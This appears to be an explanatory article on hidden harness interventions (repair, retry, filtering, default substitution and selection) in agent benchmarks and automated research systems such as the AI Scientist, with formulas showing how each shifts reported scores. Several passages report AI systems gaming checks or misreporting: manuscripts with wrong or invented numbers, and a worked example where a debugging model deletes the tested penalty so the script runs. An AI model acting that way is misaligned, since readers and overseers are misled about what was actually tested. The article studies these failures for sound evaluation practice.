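# Hidden harness interventions in automated research and agent evaluation

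## What is a harness, and when does it change a result?

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file, run a program or keep notes from one call to the next, so to carry out an experiment or take a test with more than one step, it needs ordinary software around it, called a harness (some authors write "scaffold"). The harness builds the text the model receives, executes the actions the model writes, handles errors, stops the run and records the results. A model together with its harness is an agent. Researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and also use them to do research, sometimes through to a finished paper.

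A harness intervention is any step in which the harness alters, replaces, repeats or removes something the model produced or chose. Most interventions are mundane, and whether one matters depends on what someone later claims based on the result.

### One run, from script to paper

The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university partners, runs experiments to test machine-learning ideas and writes a manuscript. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. The simpler one starts from a human-written code template and edits it with Aider, a coding assistant that runs on a language model.

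Suppose an edit leaves out a closing bracket, so Python cannot parse the script and the run fails. The harness detects the failure, captures the error log and sends it with the failing code back to Aider, which writes a patch. The harness then runs the patched script, with a limit of 7,200 seconds per experiment, and can repeat this loop up to four times. Once a run succeeds, the system records the metrics, plots and observations in an experimental journal and later writes the Results section from it.

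A number in the finished paper may therefore come from the original script or from its fourth patch. A patch that restores a missing bracket does not change the experiment. But the loop ends once the script runs without crashing, so a patch that deleted the crashing line would also end it, and that deletion might remove the condition being tested.

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the testing terms used to describe such a run. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial is one attempt at it, and a grader is the logic that scores some aspect of the performance. The grader for a coding task is often a set of unit tests, while the AI Scientist uses an automated reviewer to score the finished manuscript. The trace (or transcript) is the complete record of a trial.

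Harness interventions make two of these terms, "trial" and "trace", harder to apply. If each attempt is a trial, a harness that tries three times without reporting it and stores only the last attempt has run three trials and recorded one. Anthropic treats the trace, for its own interface, as the full list of messages sent to and from the model. If a harness fixes a bracket in a reply after receiving it, that list may not show the change. A usable trace also needs to include the harness's own actions, ideally as intervention records, which are log entries that give what the harness changed, why, and the content before and after.

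### Software that tests and software that runs

*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) traces the word "harness" from the straps that tie a draught animal to a cart to its use in software engineering. There, a test harness is the set of scripts and stand-in components that run code under controlled conditions. Machine learning researchers later adopted the term for the evaluation harness, which puts a system through standard tasks and computes a score. The agent harness came after that. De Macedo distinguishes the two by when they operate, since an evaluation harness measures after the task has ended and an agent harness acts during it.

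An evaluation harness can produce a misleading score without changing the run. In *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, Santillana (2026) found that two small models scored 0.660 and 0.650 on tool use under a keyword-matching harness, but a strict check showed that the second made no valid tool calls. The harness had credited it for mentioning tools in prose.

In agent evaluation, the layer that tests the agent and the layer that runs it overlap. Anthropic lists supplying instructions and tools among the evaluation harness's jobs, though this is part of running the agent, and adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. The code that reads a model's reply often serves both purposes. In *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), language models played repeated hide-and-seek against programmed opponents. When the software recovered a move from a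 malformed reply, that move both advanced the game and entered the score. We use "harness" here for both layers, because assigning such a step to one or the other makes little difference to what the score means.

### Three procedures

To compare five models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) gives an exact definition of the running layer. It defines a harness as a triple of procedures, $h = (C_h, U_h, T_h)$. A run begins in the task's initial state $s_0$, then loops through three steps.

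First, $C_h$ turns the current state $s_t$ into the context $c_t$, which is everything the model sees at step $t$. The model $m$ then draws a response $a_t$ from its distribution $\pi_m$ given that context, which is the only step the model performs. Last, $U_h$ carries out the response in the task's environment, receives the observation $o_t$ and writes the new state $s_{t+1}$. The state holds the history, the files, any plan and the remaining budget. Before each round, $T_h$ checks the state, and the loop continues as long as $T_h(s_t) = 0$. The agent is the pair $(m, h)$, and the grader scores the whole trajectory.

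The bracket repair sits inside $U_h$. The model produced $a_t$, but the environment executed $a'_t$ instead, and the next state reflects $a'_t$. From then on, the model responds to a history that it only partly produced. A retry draws again from $\pi_m$, usually with an error message added to the context. Wang and colleagues count retry and stopping rules, output limits and sampling settings as parts of the harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness just as broadly, with the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". Its list of components includes hooks and middleware, meaning code that enforces fixed checks whatever the model does.

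However, the triple describes a single episode. Discarding an episode or keeping the best of ten happens after $T_h$ has stopped the loop, so the triple doesn't cover it. A full account of a published number has to include this selection too.

### Five kinds of intervention

Auto-repair means changing a faulty output, script or document so that it parses, runs or compiles. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) contains a small example: a harness revision that repaired backslashes in JSON, a structured text format, along with some terminal handling, cut the turns lost to parser errors from 35 to 23. (The agent then solved nine of 50 validation tasks, against 13 for the same model under the earlier harness, so fewer errors did not mean more solved tasks.)

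A retry runs a step again after an invalid or failed attempt. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), the harness retries a request a limited number of times after a temporary service error and records only the final outcome.

Filtering removes outputs, runs or tasks before anyone counts results. The AI Scientist discards research ideas that resemble the existing literature too closely.

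In default substitution, the harness uses a preset or earlier value, action or verdict when the model's own is missing, invalid or overwritten. For example, Xie and colleagues' software played a random move in the hide-and-seek game when a model's reply yielded no usable move.

Selection means choosing which of several completed results to carry forward or report. In the more open-ended version of the AI Scientist, a language model reviews the experiments at the end of each stage and picks the most promising one as the starting point for the next stage.

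The categories can overlap. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) examined twelve open-source harnesses that use language models to search code for security flaws. Three of them treat a reply they cannot parse as "no vulnerability". This is a default verdict, but it affects the final report in the same way as filtering, because any real finding in that reply is lost.

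Engineers have ordinary reasons for these interventions. The open-ended AI Scientist takes from several hours to more than 15 hours to produce a paper, so it is impractical for someone to watch each run for small errors such as a missing bracket. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test of the first version, found that coding errors kept five of twelve ideas from running, even with automatic debugging. In the hide-and-seek game, each match has 50 rounds and every move affects later ones, so one unreadable reply would halt the match unless the harness replaced it. Developers also add steps to reduce cost and false alarms, and Evron traces most of the losses in security scanners to those steps.

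### What the result is supposed to show

A single result can support different kinds of claims. A model claim is about what a model can do. A system claim is about what a model and a harness do together. A finding claim is about the scientific result that the system reports, such as that one training method beats another.

Readers of benchmark tables can easily confuse the first two, since the tables usually list scores under model names. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, observe that readers treat the same score as a property of the model, a measure of progress on the benchmark and a property of the agent. They argue that only the last reading is well defined. The distinction also matters for explaining a gain. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, describe an automated search for a better harness for a small model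 with fixed weights. An audit traced the apparent recovery in the model's performance to rows that the starting harness had left unparsed.

A condition for model claims comes from Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. Let $D_{\text{claimed}}$ be the decisions that a benchmark claims to measure and $D_{\text{model}}$ the decisions that its harness leaves to the model. The model claim is interpretable only if

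$$D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}}.$$

When the condition fails, researchers can either give the decisions back to the model or relabel the score as the performance of a system. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the score must also depend on whether the work is correct. The most conservative number to report alongside a claim about a model is the strict score, which is the share of all assigned tasks that the model solves on its first attempt, with no changes to its output. Unusable output counts as failure.

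ComtradeBench shows how a retry rule can invalidate one claim without affecting another. An agent has to fetch every page of records from a simulated trade-data service that sometimes fails, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the rest. In the original harness, fixed code retried failed requests, moved through the pages, cleaned the records and submitted them. Two frontier models, Kimi and Claude, each averaged 97.5, while a script with no language model scored 96.8.

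The system claim is that this software, including its retries, retrieves the records despite faults. The original scorer couldn't establish this, because it gave an invented set of records the same mark as the correct one. But when Zhang and colleagues checked the submissions against the true records, the original harness still performed almost perfectly. The system claim therefore holds for any deployment that includes the same retry code. The scores are no evidence for the model claim, that Kimi or Claude can recover from a failing service, because neither model had to recover from anything. When the model made all the decisions and the records were checked against the truth, eight models scored from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.000 for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B.

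That spread should not be attributed to retrying alone. Full control also required the models to write out the cleaned records themselves, so a zero may reflect clerical errors as much as bad judgement. In an intermediate set-up, where the models decided only whether to retry or skip after a fault, they never skipped in 120 episodes. The retry rule still invalidates the claim about the models because it removes the evidence needed to test that claim, regardless of what the models would have done without it.

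The cause of a failure also matters. Repeating a request that the provider's server dropped before the model answered doesn't give the model an extra attempt, but repeating one because the answer was unusable gives it a second chance that strict scoring would not allow.

A system can work as designed and still report a false finding. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* describes an experiment in which the system was meant to vary a parameter of a cross-validation method over the values 2, 3, 4 and 5. The script ran but kept the parameter at 2, and the system did not re-run the baseline. The new method then appeared to outperform ordinary cross-validation, which is impossible because the method is designed in a way that can only save energy. A harness that checks only whether code executes cannot catch this error, and neither can a benchmark that counts completed papers.

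### When an intervention is hidden

An intervention is hidden if it is neither named nor counted in anything the reader of the result receives. Evron gives a two-rule test for this, written for security scanners that lose findings.

The first rule is that only what reaches the consumer counts: the report, its machine-readable version, a comment posted on the code under review, the exit status, and any file that the tool's documentation names as an output. Console text, error streams, internal logs and scratch files do not count. A side file counts only if the report points to it directly.

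Under the second rule, a loss is disclosed if a deliverable names the lost item, under any label, or if it gives a count of skipped items that changed because of the loss and that a reader can connect to that loss. A smaller total alone is not enough.

Borderline cases show how the rules work. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review leaves findings in documentation files out of the comment that reviewers read, but writes them in full to a results file named in its documentation, so Evron classes the loss as disclosed. Visa's scanner skips a test folder, but its report shows one excluded directory of that name, so this loss also counts as disclosed. OpenAnt, a scanner that Evron helps maintain, ignored files without a recognised extension. Its file total was one lower and it wrote a line about the skip to the error stream, but the loss still counts as silent. Such losses can occur without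 bad faith. Evron describes them as engineering choices and ordinary bugs, and several maintainers fixed theirs after hearing of them.

The rules also apply outside security, to repairs, retries, substitutions and selections. For a research result, the deliverables are the paper, its appendices and any files it points to. Xie and colleagues satisfy the rules. In their appendix, they report 24 repaired moves among 5,000 decisions for one group of runs, and 1,184 random moves among 12,000 for the smallest model they tested with structured replies, so almost a tenth of that model's moves were not its own. They call a score that includes any such move "deployed-system payoff" to distinguish it from the performance of the model's correctly parsed actions.

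A stated repair policy is weaker disclosure than a report of the repairs behind each result. Yamada and colleagues disclose that the AI Scientist may attempt a repair up to four times per experiment, so readers know that repairs can happen. Someone reading one of the generated papers also needs to know whether a repair was made to get a particular number, and they can't see that from the paper if it is recorded only in the system's internal log.

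## How does each kind of intervention change the number that is measured?

A benchmark score estimates a quantity called the estimand. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) points out that the same runs can support several estimands, and that a ranking under one may not hold under another. A harness intervention changes the estimand. For example, a score with retries estimates success over several attempts instead of success on the first.

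### A formula for each intervention

In the simplest case, a model answers each task once and each answer is right or wrong. Let $v$ be the share of tasks on which the model's output is valid, meaning that the harness can use it unchanged, and let $a$ be the share of valid answers that are correct. The strict score, which counts invalid output as zero, is then $va$. *Benchy* (2026), a proposal for a common benchmark format, applies the same rule. It stores an empty score for invalid output to distinguish it from a wrong answer, but counts the empty score as zero in the average.

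Filtering removes the invalid outputs and reports $a$, which is the strict score divided by $v$. It therefore raises the score more for models that produce valid output less often.

Default substitution keeps every task in the average and reports

$$va + (1-v)d,$$

where $d$ is the share of invalid cases in which the default happens to be right. On a question with four options, a random letter gives $d = 0.25$. A default can also count against a model. Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, let language models run the companies in a simulated supply chain. At first the harness turned each failed call into an order for zero units and logged it as a rule violation, so the models appeared to break the rules more often than they did.

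The formula for auto-repair has the same form. If the harness repairs a share $r$ of the invalid outputs, and a share $c$ of the repaired outputs are correct, the score is $va + (1-v)rc$.

One retry on invalid output gives a second draw on a share $1-v$ of the tasks. That draw is valid with probability $v$, so the total share of valid output becomes $v + (1-v)v = 1-(1-v)^2$, and the score is

$$a\left(1-(1-v)^2\right).$$

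Each further retry raises the exponent by one and brings the score closer to $a$. A harness that discards nothing but retries often enough therefore reports almost the same score as one that discards invalid output.

Retrying until success is more generous, because wrong answers also get another attempt. If $p$ is the chance of success on a single attempt, up to $k$ attempts give

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

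A model that succeeds 30% of the time scores 0.83 with five attempts. Researchers call this quantity pass@k.

Harnesses often combine these steps. In *Likert or Not* (2025), language models rate how relevant documents are to a search query. The code retries an invalid rating up to three times and then assigns a relevance of zero. If we score each rating as right or wrong, the result is $a(1-(1-v)^4) + (1-v)^4 d$, where $d$ is the share of documents still without a valid rating that are irrelevant, so zero is correct for them.

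### Two models and a reversed ranking

Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks. Model A gives 70 valid answers, of which 42 are correct. Model B gives 95 valid answers, of which 50 are correct. (On so few tasks an eight-point gap could be luck, so treat these shares as the true rates.)

| What the harness does with invalid output | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure (strict score) | 42 | 50 |
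| Filters it out | 60.0 | 52.6 |
| Substitutes a default that is right half the time | 57 | 52.5 |
| Retries once | 54.6 | 52.5 |
| Repairs four fifths of it, half of those correctly | 54 | 52 |

Model B leads on the strict score but trails in every other row, because the harness can turn 30 invalid outputs from A into successes and only five from B. For defaults and repairs, A overtakes B once the intervention yields a correct answer in more than 32% of the invalid cases, which is the eight-point gap in strict score divided by A's 25 extra invalid outputs. A random guess among four options would be correct in only 25% of cases, so B would stay ahead by 51.25 to 49.5.

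Both orderings are true of something. A's answers are better when the harness can read them, and B delivers more correct answers.

*Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in a test of six systems on 2,492 multiple-choice questions about Bazi, a traditional Chinese system of fortune-telling. When invalid answers were counted as wrong, Kimi-K3 scored 75.56%, GLM-5.3 75.08% and Qwen3.8-Max 74.84%. When invalid answers were excluded, Qwen moved from third to first with 79.60%, Kimi came second with 79.52%, and GLM fell to third with 75.26%. GLM gained almost nothing because only 0.24% of its answers were invalid, compared with 4.98% for Kimi and 5.98% for Qwen.

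This case has two limits as evidence. On the original set of 3,000 questions, statistical tests could not distinguish the top three, so their true order is uncertain under either scoring rule. The score that counts invalid answers as wrong is also not fully strict, because when the log held several replies to one question, Li and Huang kept the latest one with a usable answer, so a later success could replace an earlier failure.

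### What the formulas assume

The retry formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to be valid as the first, and that the model is as accurate on the retried tasks as on the others. Neither assumption is safe. In the Bazi benchmark, questions about specific cases made up 42% of the set but produced 258 of the 306 invalid answers, and every system did worse on them. If the tasks that produce invalid answers are also harder, retrying raises the score less than the formula predicts. In the example above, A's accuracy on its retried tasks would only have to fall from 60% to 50% for the two models to tie at 52.5.

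A filtered score correctly describes the valid answers, but it equals what the model would have scored on the full set only if the missing answers resemble the valid ones.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) states the usual premise of pass@k, that attempts at the same task are independent. If task $i$ has success rate $p_i$, the correct pass@k is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^k$ over tasks. Many people instead put the average success rate into the formula. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) notes that this can overstate pass@k when success rates differ between tasks, because the formula flattens out as the success rate rises, so its average over tasks is lower than its value at the average success rate (Jensen's inequality).

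In an extreme case, a model always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 0.30, so the simple formula predicts 0.83 after five attempts, but the true figure stays at 0.30 however often the harness retries.

Real models fall somewhere between. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) treats the task success rates as draws from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The mean success rate is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the correlation between two attempts on the same task is $\rho = 1/(\alpha+\beta+1)$. The chance that all $k$ attempts fail is then

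$$\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+i}{\alpha+\beta+i}.$$

With a mean of 0.3 and five attempts, a correlation of 0.2 gives a success rate of 0.70, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.53. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends computing the metric for each task and then averaging, which is a simple remedy if someone has kept the per-task results.

In the banking benchmark *Bank-World* (2026), an agent using Opus attempted each of 25 tasks eight times. It passed six tasks every time, 11 only sometimes and eight never, so it passed 68% of tasks at least once. These counts imply an average success rate of at least 29.5%, from which the simple formula would predict at least one success in eight attempts on at least 94% of tasks. The agent using Gemini passed 19 tasks at least once, two more than Opus, but passed no task all eight times. A harness that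 retries until something works would therefore favour Gemini here, although a user who needs the same task done reliably would prefer Opus.

The assumption also determines whether retrying until success can reverse the ranking of models A and B. Under the simple formula it can't, because the result always rises with $p$. Five attempts take A to 93.4 and B to 96.9. But if each model either can or cannot solve a given task, and formatting errors occur at random on each attempt, five attempts bring A to 59.9 and B to 52.6, putting A back in the lead.

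Treating dependent attempts as independent also makes results look more precise than they are. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) used 15 tasks with five repetitions each. Its uncertainty intervals were about 1.5 times narrower when each attempt was counted as separate evidence than when the task was the unit.

Finally, a harness that stops when an attempt succeeds needs a checker to recognise success. If the checker wrongly accepts 5% of failed attempts, a task the model can never solve still "passes" within 20 attempts 64% of the time. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), a language model judged the programs, and one trained model's pass@128 fell from 96.44% to 66.51% once the judge's approvals of invalid code no longer counted.

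### What a reader can recover

A reader rarely knows $v$, $a$ or $d$, but can still bound the strict score $S$ if the publication gives the reported score $R$ and the share $u$ of tasks on which the harness intervened.

Split the reported score into $R = R_0 + R_1$, where $R_0$ is the contribution from untouched tasks and $R_1$ the contribution from touched ones. The strict score includes all of $R_0$, since nothing changed on those tasks. On the touched tasks, the model may have earned none of the credit by itself. If no intervention turned a success into a failure, it earned at most $R_1$. So $S$ lies between $R_0$ and $R$. Since $R_1$ cannot exceed $u$, it follows that

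$$\max(0,\, R-u) \le S \le R.$$

With the default that is right half the time, A's reported score is 57 and the harness intervened on 30% of its tasks, so its strict score is between 27 and 57. B's reported score is 52.5 with interventions on 5% of tasks, so its strict score is between 47.5 and 52.5. The true strict scores, 42 and 50, are inside these ranges, but the ranges overlap, so the reader can't tell which model is ahead. A reported lead shows that a model is ahead on strict score only if the lead is larger than the share of that model's tasks with interventions. Here the lead is 4.5 points and the share is 30%.

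If the publication leaves out $u$, the harness might have intervened in every task, so the lower limit drops to zero for both models. The reader then knows only that A's strict score is at most 57 and B's is at most 52.5, which isn't enough to rank the models.

Filtering is easier to correct for. If every removed output was unusable, multiplying the filtered score by $1-u$ gives the exact strict score, so A's 60.0 becomes 42 again. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) excludes invalid answers from its scores but reports the rate of valid output for each model, task and prompting method (98.49% overall), so readers can judge how much of the output each score covers.

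The value of $u$ depends on the unit used to count it. In the hide-and-seek game, random moves made up almost a tenth of the smallest model's total, and each match had 50 rounds. If the replacements fell at random, fewer than one match in 100 would have none, so $u$ counted in matches would be close to 100% and the bound would barely constrain the match results.

The reasoning behind the bound comes from work on missing data by the economist Charles Manski, who proposed in 1989 that researchers start by assuming nothing about the outcomes they failed to observe. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that the resulting range is exactly as wide as the share of missing outcomes. Such ranges can still support firm conclusions when little is missing. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) allowed every invalid or missing model answer to be anything from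 perfect to completely wrong, and 256 of 270 comparisons in the sample still kept a clear direction. The number fell to 102 once the analysis also allowed for chance in sampling the human participants.

The upper limit does not hold if an intervention removes successes. Software between a model and its tools sometimes alters a correct call, and *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) finds that analyses based on the usual trace then attribute the resulting errors to the model. Deleting tasks can also remove successes. Li and Huang cut their benchmark from 3,000 questions to 2,492, partly to make it harder, and all six systems had correctly answered 477 of the 508 deleted questions. Kimi's score dropped from 79.50% on the full set to the reported 75.56%. If a reader cannot rule out lost successes, the upper limit must rise to $R+u$ or 100%, whichever is smaller.

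### Choosing the best of several results

Selection inflates a score even if every output is valid and every measurement is honest. Suppose a team tests $n$ equally good variants of an agent, measures each with a random error of standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports the highest score. That score belongs to the variant with the largest upward error. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the average overstatement as $\sigma m_n$, where $m_n$ is the expected largest value among $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. If $\sigma$ is one point, the reported score is too high by an average of about 0.6 points with two variants, 1.5 with ten, and 1.9 with 20.

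The overstatement grows slowly with the number of variants but in direct proportion to the noise, and one point of noise is too low an estimate for many benchmarks. A score near 50% on 100 tasks has a standard error of five points. If ten variants each faced their own 100 tasks, the winner would look 7.7 points too good. Variants usually share the same tasks, so their errors are correlated, and the overstatement is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$, where $r$ is that correlation. But long runs can be extremely noisy. When Amar repeated a supply-chain game with the same random seed and no failed calls, one company's measure of order swings went from 8.0 to 134.2.

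Selecting the best score overstates quality less when the variants really differ. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows that this bias is largest when the variants are equally good. Arbuzov's version for unequal variants multiplies the overstatement by $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, where the reliability $\lambda$ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects true quality. If half the variation is real and the error is still one point, the best of ten scores about 2.2 points above the average variant, of which 1.1 points are a real improvement and 1.1 are luck.

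*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured across 1,965 datasets how much picking the best random seed changes AUC, a classifier score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For random forests, which use randomness in training, picking the best of five seeds raised AUC by 0.012, and picking the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. The gain was zero for logistic regression, which gives the same result with every seed.

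For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) submitted two identical copies of one model to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were roughly 20 points either way, so if these are ordinary 95% intervals, chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. They also found that Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. With the same noise, the best-scoring of 27 equally good variants would appear about 21 points better than it was. Meta's variants probably differed in quality, so luck would account for less than that, but readers who saw only the published score could not estimate how much luck had contributed.

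Selection can also occur when no team chooses among its own runs, because a leaderboard puts the highest score at the top. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much this overstates the top score by repeatedly drawing smaller samples of a benchmark's tasks and ranking the entries again on each sample. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and the estimated overstatement was 0.90 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.90 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated overstatement of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and was largest on a benchmark of 50 tasks. Xu and colleagues calculate that halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks.

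### Why count every assigned task?

Clinical researchers faced the filtering problem long before language models existed. A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance so that the groups start out comparable, but some patients then stop taking the drug or switch treatments. Excluding them can make the groups less comparable, even though it may seem fairer to the drug, because patients who keep to a treatment often differ from those who give up.

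The standard answer is intention-to-treat analysis. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, defines it as an analysis that includes all randomised participants and keeps each in the group they were randomly assigned to. *Why intention-to-treat matters* explains that the purpose is to preserve the comparability that randomisation created. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a companion guideline for trial protocols, warns that excluding people who did not follow the plan is most likely to cause bias when the frequency and reasons differ between groups.

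That warning applies to invalid output because its frequency depends on both the model and the set-up. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) found that invalid output was more common in smaller models, and in models prompted without the chat template, the message format they expect. In the worked example, filtering out invalid output leaves 70 tasks for model A and 95 for model B, and the 30 tasks removed for A may well be hard ones. The strict score keeps all 100 tasks for both models, just as an intention-to-treat analysis keeps all randomized participants in a trial.

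The rule is in one way easier to apply to agents than to patients. When a model writes something the harness can't use, that failure is the outcome, so there is no missing data to fill in. When a patient is lost to follow-up, the outcome is unknown, and CONSORT cautions that filling it in avoids bias only under strong assumptions.

Strict scoring combines two abilities in one number, so a score of 42 could come from a model that knows little or from one that knows more but often breaks the format. Publishing $v$ and $a$ next to the strict score shows which is the case.

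A conditional score is also the right one for some questions. *Intention‐to‐treat analyses and missing outcome data*, a tutorial for medical reviewers, notes that researchers choose an analysis according to whether they want the effect of being assigned a treatment, receiving it or sticking to it. If a company will use model A inside software that forces every answer into the correct format, malformed output will never occur in use, and 42 is too pessimistic. But the filtered score of 60 still relies on a guess about the 30 tasks without a valid answer. A's true score with the format enforced could be anywhere from 42 to 72 if enforcement leaves its other answers unchanged. It is better to run the model with the format enforced and count all 100 tasks.

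A system claim can include retries, as with ComtradeBench, but the resources they use have to count too. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) counts retries against the budget each agent gets per task, which is 120 steps, two dollars of model use and five hours.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for business software, leaves a task out of the denominator when the judging service fails or returns unreadable output. This is defensible because the agent had already finished its work and did not cause the failure, but judge failures could still be more common on long or unusual answers.

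*ETA* (2026), a paper on agents for physical tasks, gives fuller rules for separating invalid runs from failures. A run is invalid if, for instance, the environment never started or a required service was down. If the system runs out of time, calls or permitted recoveries in a working environment, the run is counted as a failure. Researchers must set these rules before seeing any results, and they discard both sides of a paired comparison if a fault may have affected one.

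A broken task, such as a question with a wrong answer key, is like a patient found after randomisation to have been ineligible for the trial. *Exclusion of enrolled participants in randomised controlled trials* lists reasons for and against removing such patients. Removing broken tasks from a benchmark is easiest to defend when the person who identifies them hasn't seen the models' answers, and when they are removed for every model.

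## Does an automatically repaired experiment still test the original idea?

Automatic repair can change an experiment so that it no longer tests the question in the paper, even if the result is measured correctly. The AI Scientist is useful for studying this because its developers published its repair loops, prompts and settings.

### How the AI Scientist repairs its work

The template-based version plans up to five experiments for each idea. It has a repair loop for each experiment and another for the manuscript. If the LaTeX source (the paper's typesetting code) does not compile, the harness corrects the errors and tries again, for up to five rounds. These repairs usually affect only the layout, but they help determine which ideas become finished papers. From 51 ideas about diffusion models, the system produced 37 compiled papers with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and only 16 with GPT-4o. Yamada and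 colleagues note that LaTeX problems kept GPT-4o from completing many of its papers.

The template-free version, which other researchers call AI Scientist-v2, organises its work as a tree. Each node is one version of the experiment, stored with its script, error messages, metrics and figures. If the script crashes, the harness marks the node "buggy". If the script finishes, a vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, inspects the figures. Any problem it flags, even an unclear label or a missing legend, also makes the node buggy. A node that passes both checks is "non-buggy".

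The harness then picks either a buggy node to debug, with a set probability, or a non-buggy node to improve. Yamada and colleagues set this probability to 1.0 and the maximum debugging depth to three for the runs behind their workshop submissions. For a comparison of models, they set the probability to 0.2 and the maximum depth to four.

The model that debugs a node receives the research idea, the failing script, its output and the comments on its figures and running time. It writes a short outline of the fix and then a complete new script, so a missing figure legend can lead to a new version of the whole experiment.

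The system works in four stages, and the first ends as soon as a script runs without errors. Yamada and colleagues give two different stopping rules for the second stage, which tunes the training settings. Their methods section requires training to have stabilised and the script to have run on at least two datasets, while their supplement requires the code to outperform the baseline. Under the supplement's rule, the system keeps editing until it gets a favourable result or runs out of attempts.

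### Running the code is not the same as testing the idea

A repair ends when the script runs and its figures look right, but the paper's claim holds only if the script implements the stated idea. The definition of a non-buggy node doesn't include that requirement. The debugging model does see the research idea, and another model, o3, criticises the code after each run, which gives some protection. However, a node can count as non-buggy regardless of o3's criticism.

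Here is an invented example. Suppose the idea is that penalising abrupt changes in a neural network's internal state makes it more accurate on long sequences. The script trains the network to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda P,$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training error, $P$ is the new penalty and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The script crashes while computing $P$ because two arrays have different lengths. The debugging model makes this change:

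```
before:  loss = task_loss + lam * penalty(states)
after:   loss = task_loss
```

The script now finishes and the figures look normal, so the node counts as non-buggy. The baseline scores 81.0% and the "penalty" version, which started from a different random seed, scores 81.4%. The paper reports a gain of 0.4 points. If the second score had been 80.6%, the paper would have reported that the penalty does harm. The runs support neither conclusion, because both trained the network the same way.

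An intervention record with the line before and after the repair reveals the change. The scores and figures do not, and the error message shows only that the penalty crashed, not how the model dealt with the crash. The AI Scientist stores the script for every node, so anyone with access to the full tree could compare the two versions. Readers have only the paper, which a model writes from a condensed summary of the experimental journal.

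A patch would be harder to spot if the model kept the penalty in the script but set $P$ to zero whenever the arrays differed in length. If this happens only for the last, shorter batch in each pass through the data, the penalty still affects nearly all of the training and the experiment is sound. If it happens for every batch, the penalty does nothing, although the final script still appears to include it. Logging $P$ at each step would distinguish these cases. Another check is to run several values of $\lambda$ with the same seed, since results identical to the last digit would suggest $\lambda$ has no effect.

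Yamada and colleagues found comparable faults in code that ran. In the paper that reviewers scored above the workshop's acceptance threshold, about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set, because the script drew both at random without checking for duplicates. Another generated paper described a network branch that processed an enlarged version of the input, but the code passed on only two of the enlarged input's dimensions, as many as the original input had. They do not say that a repair caused either fault, so these cases show only that a successful run is weak evidence of a correct experiment. For the workshop submissions, people checked whether each experiment faithfully reflected its hypothesis.

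### An early outside test

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) gave the first version of the AI Scientist a working script for a film-recommendation algorithm and asked for ways to reduce the algorithm's energy use. They supplied two ideas, and the system generated ten more using GPT-4o. Five of the twelve experiments never ran, and in these the system often cycled through flawed versions of the same code. The other seven all became manuscripts, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers.

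Beel and colleagues also measured how much the script's length changed at each iteration. The first edit added an average of 529 characters to a script of 6,260, and later edits added 118, 83, 66 and 21. In the cross-validation experiment that kept its parameter at 2, the script grew by 818 characters and then showed no net change for four iterations. Replacing the 2 with a 3 would also have left the length unchanged, so this measure could not have exposed the fault, and an auditor would need to see the changed lines.

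The model also did not re-run the baseline in the same experiment, and the harness may have contributed to that. In the prompt that Yamada and colleagues publish for the template-based version, the coding assistant is told that the baseline results are already available and that it need not run the baseline again. This saves time when an idea changes only the training method. When the idea changes how performance is measured, as this one did, the old baseline is no longer comparable. If the version that Beel and colleagues tested used the same prompt, the model was following instructions when it skipped the baseline.

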